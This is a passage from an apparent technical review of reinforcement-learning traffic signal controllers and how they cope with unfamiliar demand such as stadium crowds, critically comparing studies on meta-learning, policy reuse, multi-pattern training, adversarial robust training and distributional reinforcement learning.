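Taschin and colleagues compared MetaLight with full retraining. Adapting MetaLight took about two minutes, and retraining took about two hours. That makes adaptation about 60 times faster, although the paper reports a factor of 120. MetaLight's travel times were 22 percent longer than the retrained policy's in Scenario 1, 12 percent longer in Scenario 2, and 4 or 5 percent longer in the other three.

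In Scenario 5, where the unadapted policy had done so badly, MetaLight averaged 153 seconds, 92 better than the unadapted policy and only 6 worse than the retrained one. In Scenario 1, it averaged 97 seconds, while the unadapted policy averaged 85. The method seems to prevent the worst failure but do slightly worse in easy traffic. However, MetaLight trained on 25 varied scenarios, while the unadapted policy apparently trained for only one, so some of the improvement may come from the variety and not from the adaptation. Running MetaLight's starting point without its two-minute adaptation would have separated the two effects.

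Distance doesn't predict MetaLight's losses any better. Scenarios 2 and 4 have nearly the same shares, so they are at nearly the same KL distance from the training set, but the loss is 12 percent in Scenario 2 and 5 percent in Scenario 4.

Taschin and colleagues attribute the larger losses to too few gradient steps during adaptation. If a controller passes through states A, B, C and D, and D turns out badly, training first changes the estimate for C, then B, then A. Ordinary training repeats this many thousands of times, but MetaLight's adaptation does it perhaps one to five times, so the estimates for earlier states may still reflect the old traffic. At a junction with a decision every ten seconds, a choice that blocks another road five minutes later comes 30 decisions before its consequence.

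To test this, they trained versions of MetaLight with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 gradient steps. Travel time improved slightly up to three steps and then got worse. They consider this a partial confirmation, which seems to overstate the result. The test used the six scenarios from the original MetaLight paper, not Scenario 1, where the large loss occurred. It also doesn't show whether ten steps failed because they damaged the policy or because a starting point meant for ten steps is harder to train than one meant for three. Giving the failed controller more steps and more observations in Scenario 1 would have been a more direct test.

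All four of the study's researchers list an affiliation with Virtual Traffic Lights LLC. Tonguz is the company's founder and chief executive, according to *Ozan Tonguz*, a speaker's page from the CECIIS conference. In 2018, Tonguz described the company's product in IEEE Spectrum's *How Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication Could Replace Traffic Lights and Shorten Commutes*. Cars communicate by radio and elect one car to assign the right of way, and existing signals can be upgraded to detect cars that carry the radio. A company with a product like this may benefit if cities doubt learned signals, although Tonguz also does research on them. The comparison used MetaLight's public code, so others can repeat it, but it kept the default settings, which may not have suited the new scenarios.

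### Two minutes of computing and an hour of traffic

The two minutes are computing time, and the controller also needs observations of the new traffic. Zang and colleagues used one-hour episodes with a decision every ten seconds, which gives 360 observations per episode. A simulator can run through that hour far faster than real time, but on a match night a controller on the street would need the full hour to collect as many.

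On a real street, the controller makes 12 decisions in two minutes. It needs five minutes to collect the 30 observations for a single full-sized update, and by then the queue in the stadium-lane example has nearly reached the next junction. A full hour is longer than some crowds take to leave. Learning on the street also means trying choices that may be bad, and Zang and colleagues warn that several bad trials in a row could cause severe congestion.

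Adapting the policy in a simulator before the event avoids these problems. But engineers who know the crowd's size and direction days ahead also have time for full retraining, which takes two hours, and the retrained policy did better in all five of Taschin and colleagues' scenarios. MetaLight's speed would matter most when news arrives late. If the police close the north exit half an hour before the final whistle, engineers have time for a two-minute adaptation in a simulator but not for full retraining.

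### Choosing a policy instead of learning one

A city could also prepare several policies in advance and choose among them during the event. *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PRLight, which chooses among stored policies as part of its training. Each stored policy comes with a model that predicts the junction's next detector readings. PRLight regularly compares these predictions with the actual readings and gives the policy whose model has recently been most accurate the highest probability of taking control.

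Suppose ten cars are waiting on the road from the stadium. A model trained on ordinary evenings predicts that 4 will be left after the next green, while one trained on match nights predicts 14. If the detectors then count 13, the match-night policy is the better choice. The ten-car queue alone misleads a single policy, but the count after the green helps identify the kind of traffic. Unlike KL distance, the gap between predicted and counted queues also responds to a rise in volume on every approach.

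One test by Li and colleagues contains a kind of surge. On a simulated network of 16 junctions based on Hangzhou, vehicles enter every 4 seconds for the first 20 minutes and every 10 seconds after that, so the flow starts at 2.5 times its later rate. The stored policies came from three other traffic patterns, two of which also had periods with a vehicle about every 4 seconds, but later in the hour. After three training episodes, PRLight's average travel time was 488 seconds, compared with 758 seconds for the next best method.

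Three episodes are still three hours of traffic, and travel times took about five hours to settle. During those hours, PRLight uses the stored policies to guide a new one that is still learning. For a stadium, using the selection step alone is more promising, since a few minutes of predictions might be enough to tell a match crowd from an ordinary queue. Li and colleagues did not test that step separately. Their surge also enters from all sides, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would recognise a crowd coming from one direction.

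*CROSS* (2026) needs no new training. It clusters traffic patterns and activates different expert sub-networks for different patterns. In zero-shot tests on real-world traffic data, it did much better than other learned controllers, but a simple rule that minimises pressure was still more robust.

Other recent systems combine advance training with some adjustment during operation. *SIGMA* (2026) trains on varied synthetic traffic and emergencies, then continues to refine the policy in operation, so the problem of learning during a surge remains. In *ReasonLight*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the trained policy unchanged. A foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model, checks the policy's proposed phase against camera images and traffic rules, and can keep or change it. This cut the waiting time of emergency vehicles by up to 88.7 percent without retraining. The system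 also handled temporary traffic regulations, which are common around stadiums, but Pang and colleagues did not test it on a surge in demand.

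## Training on one demand pattern compared with three

Preparing a separate policy for each kind of event takes many training runs and a reliable way to choose among the results. A simpler approach is to train one policy on several demand patterns and hope it handles others too. In March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues tested this with two controllers of the same design trained on different demand.

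### The signal and the six patterns

The study's hypothetical junction has a main street running east–west, with two through lanes and a left-turn lane in each direction. The cross street has one through lane and one left-turn lane in each direction, and no vehicles turn right.

The signal follows the standard American layout, which has eight numbered movements in two rings of four. The signal serves one movement from each ring at a time, and a "barrier" stops main-street and cross-street movements from running together. This leaves eight permitted pairs, which are the controller's phases. On either street, the controller can serve both through movements, both left turns, or the left turn and through movement from one direction. The last kind of pair is especially useful when a crowd arrives from one side.

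Kwesiga and colleagues drew up six demand patterns, labelled A to F. They trained the single-pattern model only on A and the three-pattern model on A, B and C, and used D, E and F only for testing. The three-pattern model's training ran different patterns in parallel simulations and used the combined experience to update one policy.

The comparison signal was fully actuated, and engineers optimized its timings separately for each test pattern. They knew the demand in D, E and F, which neither learned controller had trained on, so the signal is a demanding baseline for those patterns. On a real match night, an actuated signal might well use timings meant for an ordinary evening.

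### The structural similarity index

To measure how far apart the patterns are, Kwesiga and colleagues use the *structural similarity index*, or SSIM. Researchers developed it to compare images, and Djukic, Hoogendoorn and van Lint (2013), in *Reliability assessment of dynamic OD estimation methods based on structural similarity index*, applied it to demand. A table of trips from each origin to each destination has cells much as an image has pixels. For two tables $x$ and $y$, the index is

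$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\,m_x m_y+k_1}{m_x^2+m_y^2+k_1}\times\frac{2\,c_{xy}+k_2}{v_x+v_y+k_2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a table's cells, $v$ their variance and $c_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the same cells are busy in both tables. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by almost zero. The first fraction compares total volume, and the second compares how the traffic is spread. Identical tables score 1, so Kwesiga and colleagues use 1 − SSIM as the distance.

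Suppose 200 vehicles per hour arrive from the north, 200 from the south, 600 from the east and 600 from the west. If a crowd multiplies the northern flow by 2.5, the SSIM distance from the ordinary pattern is about 0.26. If every flow is multiplied by 2.5, it is about 0.52. The KL distance would be zero in the second case, so SSIM is better for detecting a rise in volume.

SSIM ranges from −1 to 1 (*A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality*, 2026), not from 0 to 1 as Kwesiga and colleagues describe it. In the example, if the two streets swapped their traffic, SSIM would be about −1 and the distance about 2. The largest distance in the experiment, 0.603 between A and D, is therefore well below the maximum.

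For large tables, analysts usually calculate the index in small windows and average the results. The score then depends on the window size and on which zones are neighbours in the table, and *Mobsimilarity* (2021) lists several attempts to fix this. The problem matters less at a single junction, which has only a few origins and destinations. A more serious limitation for surges is that the index, like the KL distance, does not measure how tightly a crowd is bunched within the hour.

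Behara, Bhaskar and Chung (2018) propose the index for comparing whole days of travel across a region and note that special-event days can differ from regular working days. A city could use it to check which past events resemble the next one.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar patterns

Both models had trained on pattern A, and under it both had less delay than actuated control on all eight movements, with reductions of 11 to 32 percent. The average reduction across movements, not weighted by traffic, was 24.1 percent for the single-pattern model and 22.7 percent for the three-pattern model.

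Kwesiga and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that training on several patterns did not reduce performance on A, but two left turns did worse. The reduction in delay for southbound left turns fell from 29.7 to 23.4 percent, which leaves those drivers with about 9 percent more delay than under the single-pattern model. Westbound left turns had about 6 percent more.

The models differed much more on D, the pattern furthest from A. The single-pattern model did worse than actuated control on the eastbound left turn and the eastbound through movement, where demand had changed most. The three-pattern model had less delay than actuated control on most movements, including both eastbound ones.

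On E, which is close to A, both models did better than actuated control on most movements, but not the westbound through movement. On F, the three-pattern model did substantially better than the single-pattern model on the main-street left turns and the cross-street through movements, which were among the busiest. The paper shows the delays on D, E and F only as graphs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

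Training on three demand patterns took longer than training on one. The single-pattern model's reward levelled off before about 500 episodes of one simulated hour each, and the three-pattern model's levelled off after about 1,250. If the three patterns had equal shares of those 1,250 episodes, each took about 417, which is no more than the single pattern took. Both models continued to 5,000 episodes without significant improvement.

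On D, the three-pattern model also caused slightly more delay than actuated control on the northbound and southbound left turns, which carry only 60 vehicles per hour each. This follows from a reward based on total delay. Making 60 drivers wait 20 seconds longer adds 1,200 vehicle-seconds of delay an hour, while saving 600 drivers 3 seconds each removes 1,800. During a surge, the imbalance between movements would be larger, and drivers waiting to cross the crowd's route could have the worst delays at the junction.

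A different reward can limit this. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* rewards the controller for each car it lets through, in proportion to the car's travel time raised to the power 0.25, so a car that has taken 320 seconds counts twice as much as one that has taken 20. In heavy traffic, controllers trained with a stronger version of this weighting outperformed those trained without any.

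### Variety or closeness

Adding B and C made the training traffic more varied, but it also brought it closer to the test pattern, D, which is 0.603 from A and 0.349 from B. The result on D is therefore not clear evidence that variety in training makes a controller robust. The table gives the distance from the test pattern to the nearest pattern each model trained on.

| Test pattern | Single-pattern model | Three-pattern model | Outcome |
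|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both better than actuated control on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Three-pattern model clearly better on several busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Only the single-pattern model worse than actuated control on eastbound traffic |

The models performed similarly when their closest training patterns were about equally far from the test pattern, and the three-pattern model did better when it had the closer one. Closeness alone could explain these results. Variety may also have helped, but this experiment cannot separate the two effects. Training a third model on B alone would have helped separate them. If that model had done as well on D as the three-pattern model, the benefit would have come from including a similar pattern, not from variety.

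D and F are also only 0.103 apart, so the two tests on demand very different from the training demand are nearly the same test. No model trained on D, so the results don't show how well a controller prepared for that traffic could have served it. The three-pattern model may have achieved nearly all of the possible improvement over actuated control, or only half of it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about bad training runs. Kwesiga and colleagues ran each test on A ten times, but all ten simulations used the same trained policies. They report one model of each kind, so the single-pattern model's poor result on D could partly reflect an unlucky training run, and the three-pattern model could have had a lucky one.

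Kwesiga and colleagues also kept the junction's volume-to-capacity ratio between 0.5 and 1.05. Below that range, they explain, minimum greens leave the controller little to adjust. When demand is well above capacity, most greens run to their maximum, and both learned and actuated control behave much like a fixed plan. The range is sensible for comparing controllers, but it excludes surges that overload the whole junction by more than 5 percent. It can still include some stadium crowds, because a crowd on one approach can overload its usual green share while the junction as a whole has room, as in the quieter version of the stadium-lane example.

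The biggest difference from an event is that average arrival rates stayed constant throughout each run, although individual vehicles arrived at random. The tests also discarded the first 15 minutes as a warm-up, which is normal practice for steady traffic. In a surge, a good response during those minutes could prevent the queue from reaching the next junction. The experiment therefore shows how the controllers handle a different demand pattern once it is established, but not how they handle the change to it.

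### Randomized demand and its cost on ordinary days

*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* trained its controller on much more varied demand than three patterns provide. Each 20-minute episode had a random total flow, split randomly among twelve lanes. The total and the split both changed gradually during the episode, and the total could rise or fall by at most 1,500 vehicles per hour.

The researchers tested one trained controller on 150 random one-hour episodes and tuned the conventional signals separately for each episode. At the heaviest flows, 4,500 to 5,500 vehicles per hour, the learned controller served 86 percent of the vehicles and max-pressure served 82 percent. Another controller, trained the same way for a junction in Freiburg, Germany, cut average travel time by nearly 30 percent on an ordinary day's recorded traffic. Random training evidently did not prevent good performance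 on ordinary demand. But the researchers did not compare either controller with one trained on a single demand pattern, so the effect of randomizing is unknown.

Demand drawn at random from wide ranges can still include few event-like crowds. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's after-event surge, about 40 percent of the traffic came from the venue side. When the shares of twelve lanes are drawn at random, a given approach gets that much in only about one draw in fifty, and at both the start and the end of an episode in about one episode in two thousand. The lanes vary independently, so a high share on one tends to offset a low share on its neighbour, whereas a stadium crowd fills several lanes of one approach together.

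*TransferLight* (Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) produces peaks more readily by drawing each route's departure times from a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When both are 1, vehicles leave at a constant average rate. When both are 10, the rate halfway through the episode is about 3.5 times the average. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$, the rate starts at ten times the average and then falls. Both parameters vary at random between 1 and 10, so training includes peaks of many shapes, and one route can peak while others are quiet.

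Schmidt and colleagues also trained their controller on random road networks. Without further training, it roughly matched max-pressure at a single junction in Cologne and did better than every comparison method on a network of eight junctions. They did not test it on an event surge or train a version with constant departure rates, so their results don't show whether the random peaks helped.

Some methods for generating demand remove surges on purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *GeneraLight*) had only eleven hours of recorded traffic from one junction in Hangzhou, so they trained a neural network to generate more. To keep the results realistic, they penalized large changes in total volume and abrupt changes from one interval to the next. Even without surges, their controller's average travel time rose from 106 seconds on traffic similar to the training data to 459 seconds on the test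 traffic that differed most from it. The next best method they tried averaged 530 seconds on that traffic. Some of the increase may have been unavoidable, since nobody trained a controller on the same test traffic for comparison.

Most studies vary several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much varied training worsens performance on base demand. *AttendLight* (2020) trained one model for many junctions and traffic data sets. Its travel times averaged 13 percent longer than those of models trained separately for each case, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the gap was much larger in some cases. In *ADLight* (2022), drivers waited about 2.3 seconds longer under models trained for many environments. Both figures include the effect of learning different road layouts, which a controller for one stadium junction would not need to do. The small losses on pattern A are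 a better guide, though they come from only three steady patterns.

Randomized training can improve results even at ordinary volumes. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another to approximate the move to a real street. One controller trained with traffic between 0.85 and 1.18 times the base volume, and with random driving behaviour and sensor errors. At base volume in the second simulator, its queues were 26.6 percent shorter than those of a controller trained without randomization. The gain may have come mostly from the random driving behaviour and sensor errors, because the test did not change the volume.

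Randomizing is not always the best remedy, however. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for handling differences between a simulator and the place where a controller is used. The most effective methods generally estimated what had changed, such as the true number of vehicles behind a noisy sensor reading. Training a policy to be insensitive to the change was usually less effective. The study kept demand the same, so its result may not carry over to surges, but it suggests also giving a surge-trained controller an estimate of the current arrival rate.

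### A training set of surges

Ordinary traffic counts may contain too few surges to train on. In the Kuwaiti data behind *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the largest natural shift in demand was the change from weekday to weekend. Engineers would therefore have to add artificial surges to ordinary traffic. Each surge needs a direction, a multiplier for the flow on that approach, a start time and a duration.

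The choice of test surges matters as much as that of training surges. Suppose a controller trains on 1,000 surges with multipliers spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. A random test multiplier from the same range will almost always be within 0.001 of one used in training, so a good result shows little about unfamiliar surges. Holding out whole ranges of multipliers from training avoids this. The values below are illustrative.

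| Property | Used in training | Held out for testing | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | North, south or east | West | The response depends on which lanes fill up |
| Multiplier | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | The policy extrapolates badly to longer queues |
| Onset | After the evening peak | During the evening peak | The policy relies on the hour, or on starting with short queues |
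| Duration | 15 to 60 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes | The policy acts as if the surge will soon end |

Direction may be the hardest of these for a plain neural network to handle. It has separate weights for each lane, so training on crowds from the north won't necessarily improve its response to crowds from the west. Networks that apply the same weights to every approach, as *TransferLight* does, are more likely to handle a new direction well.

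Each test of the other three properties should change as little else as possible. A longer surge usually produces a longer queue too, so a failure could come from the surge's duration or the queue's length. In the busier version of the stadium-lane example, the lane can serve at most 810 vehicles per hour. One hour of arrivals at 1,000 per hour leaves a queue of 190 vehicles, and so do two hours at 905 per hour. If a controller handles the first surge well and the second badly, an unfamiliar queue length is unlikely to be the initial cause, and the controller's learned expectations about future arrivals are the more likely explanation.

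As a similar precaution, the onset test needs a reference controller trained on surges under the same conditions. A surge during the evening peak meets more cross traffic and may exceed the junction's capacity, so some extra delay is unavoidable, and the reference would show how much. If the tested controller's inputs include the time of day, running identical traffic with the clock set to a different hour would show whether the controller relies on the clock.

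Engineers should also hold some combinations of crowd direction and size out of training. For example, a controller could train on small crowds from the north and on both small and large crowds from the east, then be tested on a large crowd from the north. Its training would have included that direction and that size, but never together. A failure would suggest that the controller had only learned to handle particular events, which is a serious weakness at a stadium where police may send the usual crowd out by a different road.

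The training set also needs ordinary evenings, including some on which a stalled bus creates a long queue, so that the controller doesn't learn to treat every long queue as the result of an event crowd. Tests on ordinary evenings would then measure how much surge training worsens performance under base demand.

Each held-out range needs its own surge-trained reference controller, plus a base-trained controller and actuated control for comparison. The simulation should run until the queues clear so that the results include the longest waits. Engineers would also need to repeat the training perhaps 30 times to reveal rare bad policies, and report the worst runs and the worst-served drivers.

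This would take a lot of computing. Three directions, three sizes and four durations make 36 kinds of surge. One training run would take about 15,000 simulated hours if each kind needed about 417 one-hour episodes, as in Kwesiga and colleagues' experiment, and 30 runs would take about 450,000. The figure could be lower if what a controller learns from one surge helps with similar ones, or higher because surges take longer than an hour to clear. Engineers could also divide the training time unevenly. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* does this by favouring the demand patterns its controller handles worst.

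## Training against the worst mix of demand on nine intersections

To train a controller more on the demand it handles worst, engineers have to find that demand, which can change as the controller learns. In a December 2025 paper, Pei and colleagues used a second neural network to find it. They trained nine neighbouring signals in the usual way, trained the second network to produce traffic that made those signals perform badly, and then trained the signals again on that traffic.

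### Average return and worst return

Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with network weights $\theta$ under demand pattern $k$. For a set of $K$ patterns, the average and worst returns are

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k(\theta),\qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\min_{k}\,J_k(\theta)$$

Training that gives every pattern equal time maximises the average. *Distributionally robust* training tries to raise the worst return, whichever pattern that comes from.

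The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose policy A has returns of −20, −20 and −80 under three demand patterns, and policy B has −45, −45 and −50. A has the better average, −40 against about −47, but the worse minimum, −80 against −50.

The worst return also ignores how often each pattern occurs. Forty surge hours make up less than half a percent of a year's average, but if a surge is the pattern the controller handles worst, $J_{\text{worst}}$ depends only on the surge. Raising the worst return may lengthen delays on ordinary days, so Pei and colleagues wanted to raise it while at least preserving the average.

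### An adversary that mixes demand patterns

The simulated roads form a three-by-three grid, with block lengths taken from central Athens. All nine signals run copies of one PPO policy. Each copy receives 79 numbers describing the traffic at its own junction and the states of its own and neighbouring signals. Four of its eight phases give green to all traffic on a single approach, which would suit a crowd arriving from one direction. The reward, summed over all nine junctions, rises with average speed and falls with queue length.

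The training has four steps:

1. Train the signals on even demand, with the same flow from each of the grid's twelve outer edges and a random destination for every vehicle.
2. Draw up eight demand patterns. One comes from recorded trips in Athens. The other seven are artificial: a nearly uniform pattern, one towards the centre, one away from it, two along north–south and east–west corridors, and two diagonal ones.
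3. Train the second network, the adversary, while the signals' policy stays fixed. Every 600 seconds, the adversary receives the average speed and density at each junction and outputs eight weights that sum to one. The weights determine the demand for the next 600 seconds, and the adversary's reward is the total time that vehicles spend waiting.
4. Freeze the adversary and fine-tune the signals on the demand it produces.

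If $\lambda^{(k)}$ lists the inflows of pattern $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the demand in each 600-second window is

$$\lambda_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\,\lambda^{(k)}$$

This blends the traffic flows, and a blend can be easier to handle than the patterns in it. Suppose one pattern sends 2,000 vehicles an hour from the north and 500 from the south, and another does the reverse. Both streams share a green phase, which must be long enough for the busier one. The busier stream carries 2,000 vehicles an hour under either pattern but only 1,250 under an equal blend. An adversary would therefore often do best to put nearly all its weight on one pattern. It could also make control harder by switching patterns between windows, because the queues from one window are still there when the next begins. Pei and colleagues do not report which mixes the adversary chose.

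The method comes from a study of parcel sorting in Amazon's warehouses, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, where the adversary picks a single pattern each time. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) show that the adversary could do no more harm with a mix, if a mix means drawing one pattern at random. The expected reward is then a weighted average of the rewards under each pattern, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

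### Shorter queues on every pattern

To compare the original and fine-tuned controllers, Pei and colleagues ran each one ten times on every pattern, for one simulated hour per run. Neither controller had trained on the ninth pattern, which comes from a well-known test scenario based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The table shows the most informative rows, with queues measured in vehicles across the whole grid and speeds in metres per second. The artificial patterns are numbered 0 to 6.

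| Demand pattern | Queue, original | Queue, fine-tuned | Change | Speed, original | Speed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 105.2 | 32.9 | −69% | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Artificial pattern 5 | 64.6 | 51.3 | −21% | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Artificial pattern 6 | 60.1 | 39.9 | −34% | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Average of all eight | 74.0 | 39.8 | −46% | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Sioux Falls (unseen) | 65.7 | 38.4 | −42% | 6.8 | 8.4 |

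Queues fell by 21 to 69 percent, and the longest average queue on any pattern fell from 105.2 vehicles to 51.3. Most of the drop in the longest queue reflects the general improvement across patterns, because if every queue had shrunk by the average 46 percent, the longest would still have fallen to 56.5 vehicles.

The original controller had the most trouble with the Athens pattern, which is odd because it had trained on balanced traffic and Pei and colleagues describe this pattern as relatively balanced. It may have struggled because its training episodes lasted only 15 minutes, so it never faced a queue that had been building for longer. The tests lasted an hour, and the fine-tuning episodes lasted two hours and 40 minutes. Queues also fell by at least 21 percent on the nearly uniform pattern, which hardly differs from the original training demand, so unfamiliar directions can't explain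 the original controller's poor results there.

The Sioux Falls result is encouraging, but it shows little about demand that is both unfamiliar and difficult. The original controller's queue on that pattern was already shorter than its average over the other eight.

The worst pattern also depends on the measure. Under artificial pattern 6, the original controller had its shortest queue but also its lowest speed. This can happen if many cars are crawling, because the controller's queue input counts only cars that have nearly stopped.

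After fine-tuning, the Athens pattern went from the longest queue to the shortest, and pattern 5, which had improved least, became the worst. The adversary was frozen, so it could not adapt to this change and may have kept sending traffic that was hard for the original controller but that the improved one already handled well. It also faced a distribution shift, because a better controller produces speeds and densities that the adversary rarely received in training.

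### Variety, extra training or the adversary

Fine-tuning used eight demand patterns instead of one, longer episodes, and an adversary to choose the traffic, and it added about 2,100 simulated hours to the original 7,500. Any of these changes could have shortened the queues. Pei and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a copy of the original controller fine-tuned for the same time on the eight patterns in equal proportions. Equal-weight training on varied demand, without an adversary, had helped Kwesiga and colleagues' controller at a single junction.

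The warehouse study did include a comparison of this kind. In a small simulated warehouse with nine patterns of arriving parcels, robots send a parcel round again when the chutes for its destination are full. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues measured how often this happened under several forms of training:

| Training | Parcels sent round again |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the nine patterns | 2.16% |
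| Robust method, pattern picked at random | 1.56% |
| Robust method, pattern picked by the adversary | 0.56% |
| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% |

In the warehouse, training with the adversary worked much better than training on varied patterns alone, and one policy did almost as well as nine specialised ones. This makes it more plausible that an adversary also helps traffic signals. But a warehouse has no spillback, and its adversary picks a pattern for each decision, while the one on the Athens grid sets a blend for ten minutes.

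In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues improved a controller with random variation alone, which is some evidence in the other direction. They simulated five signals on a main road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied the share of cars making each turn by a random factor, then rescaled the shares to add up to one. All training used a peak hour with about 4,800 vehicles.

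Among controllers that also received data from neighbouring junctions, training with random turns cut average travel time at the peak from 250 to 231 seconds. In an off-peak hour with about 1,800 vehicles, which none of them had trained on, it cut travel time from 130 to 124 seconds. Max-pressure and a fixed plan were both faster off-peak than the controller trained without random turns, but slower than the one trained with them. However, random turns raised average waiting time at the peak by 7 percent.

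In July 2026, the Athens-grid team published a follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, that removes two of the earlier weaknesses. The original controllers now cycle equally through all eleven demand patterns, and the adversary keeps learning during fine-tuning. The researchers tested four learning methods on a 25-signal grid and a 30-signal model of central Monaco. IA2C and MA2C are actor-critic methods, and IQL-LR is Q-learning with a linear function instead of a deep network. The table gives the reduction in queue length after fine-tuning, on average and on the worst pattern.

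| Learning method | Grid, average | Grid, worst pattern | Monaco, average | Monaco, worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 4% | 18% | 72% | 73% |
| MA2C | 16% | 27% | 29% | 3% |
| IQL-LR | 34% | 20% | 79% | 74% |
| PPO | 83% | 87% | 75% | 74% |

The original controllers trained on every pattern, so the variety of patterns no longer explains the difference, but extra training still could. They trained for a million steps, and fine-tuning added 1,000 episodes of 1,320 decisions each. If a step is one decision, the fine-tuned controllers had more than twice as much training in total. The follow-up leaves a comparison with longer ordinary training to future work.

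If the adversary caused most of the gain, we would expect the worst pattern to improve more than the average. This clearly happened only with the two actor-critic methods on the grid. In Monaco, the worst pattern improved by about as much as the average or, with MA2C, by much less. These results fit a general benefit from more training at least as well as a benefit from the adversary.

Neither study compares its controllers with fixed-time, actuated or max-pressure signals, so an 83 percent shorter queue could mean that the fine-tuned controller is excellent or that the original was very poor. According to the follow-up, the largest percentage gains in speed arise partly because the original controllers had left traffic almost at a standstill.

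### Demand that changes direction but not volume

Each of the eight patterns on the Athens grid has a total inflow of 5,000 vehicles per hour. Since the weights sum to one, every mix has the same total:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \times 5{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

The adversary can therefore move traffic from one side of the grid to another but cannot add any, whereas total traffic rose by about a third in the 2019 after-event surge. All vehicles also enter at the outer edges, so no pattern includes a crowd leaving a car park inside the grid. The follow-up also redistributes a constant total. These experiments therefore test changes in direction, but not the combination of changed direction and higher volume that did the most damage in Taschin and colleagues' tests.

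Huang and colleagues deliberately kept volume fixed because a reward based on waiting times rises and falls with the amount of traffic, however good the policy is, and this can destabilise learning. The controller in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* trained successfully on widely varying volumes, so the difficulty can be overcome.

Simply adding heavier patterns to the adversary's choices could create another problem, because the adversary is rewarded for all waiting, including waiting that no controller could prevent. Suppose a huge surge causes 500 vehicle-hours of waiting, of which 480 are unavoidable, and a moderate one causes 300, of which 50 are unavoidable. The adversary gets a higher reward for choosing the huge surge, although training on it can reduce waiting by at most 20 vehicle-hours, compared with 250 for the moderate one. The formula for $J_{\text{worst}}$ has the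 same flaw.

A better reward for the adversary would be the difference in waiting time between the current controller and a reference controller trained on surges. The adversary would then look for demand on which the current controller has the most to learn. This would require a reference controller for each pattern, which is feasible for eight patterns but not for every possible mix.

### The worst pattern and the worst run

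$J_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst of several averages, so it can miss a rare disaster. Suppose that on pattern A all ten runs have an average queue of 50 vehicles, while on pattern B nine runs have 30 and one has 200. The averages are 50 and 47, so A counts as the worst pattern and training concentrates on it, even though the run with the 200-vehicle queue is on B.

Pei and colleagues show the spread between runs for the worst patterns and acknowledge that some runs of the fine-tuned controller were no better than those of the original controller, or slightly worse. But all ten runs on a pattern used the same trained policy, so they don't show how often training produces a bad controller. Applying a measure such as CVaR to separately trained controllers would address this more directly.

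### Learning the distribution of returns

An older approach to robustness changes what the network learns to predict without changing the training traffic. In *distributional* reinforcement learning, the network estimates the full distribution of possible future returns rather than only their average, which is the ordinary Q-value. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, applied this to signals and tested it under doubled demand.

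Their network takes an extra input, $\tau$, between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return, $Z_\tau(s,a)$. With $\tau=0.1$, for example, it estimates the level that the return will fall below one time in ten. Training teaches it this with a lopsided penalty, in which an estimate that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too low. Averaging over all quantiles gives the ordinary Q-value:

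$$Q(s,a)=\int_0^1 Z_\tau(s,a)\,d\tau$$

Shi and colleagues trained one network this way and another in the standard way. They converted each network's Q-values into scores that sum to one, then combined the scores, weighting the standard network 0.6 and the distributional one 0.4. The signal takes the action with the highest combined score.

Both networks were trained on small random road layouts with no surges. The table gives total travel time on a new layout, in hundreds of seconds, averaged over 30 sets of simulated trips. The greedy rule changes phase when more of the approaching cars are stopped than moving.

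| Controller | Normal traffic | Doubled traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 1,182 | 13,902 |
| Greedy rule | 670 | 15,151 |
| Separate Q-network for each signal | 1,242 | 14,113 |
| Standard network shared by all signals | 501 | 6,051 |
| Standard and distributional combined | 502 | 5,030 |

All of these totals rose at least tenfold when traffic doubled, though twice as many cars would only have doubled them if trips had taken no longer. The combined controller matched the standard shared network in normal traffic and had 17 percent less travel time when traffic doubled. The greedy rule went from third best to worst, so simple rules are not always the safer choice in a surge. The separate Q-networks, whose design is based on Rodrigues and Azevedo's, did slightly worse than fixed-time control at both traffic levels, so their poor result in the surge isn't clear evidence of distribution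 shift.

The figures leave out cars still stuck at the end of each 1,000-second simulation, and there was no controller trained on doubled traffic to show how much of the increase was avoidable.

The comparison doesn't show that learning the distribution caused the improvement, because combining any two networks can average out some of their errors. A pair of standard networks would have been a useful control. In further tests, the distributional network on its own did better than the standard one on small, crowded road networks but worse on large ones with normal traffic.

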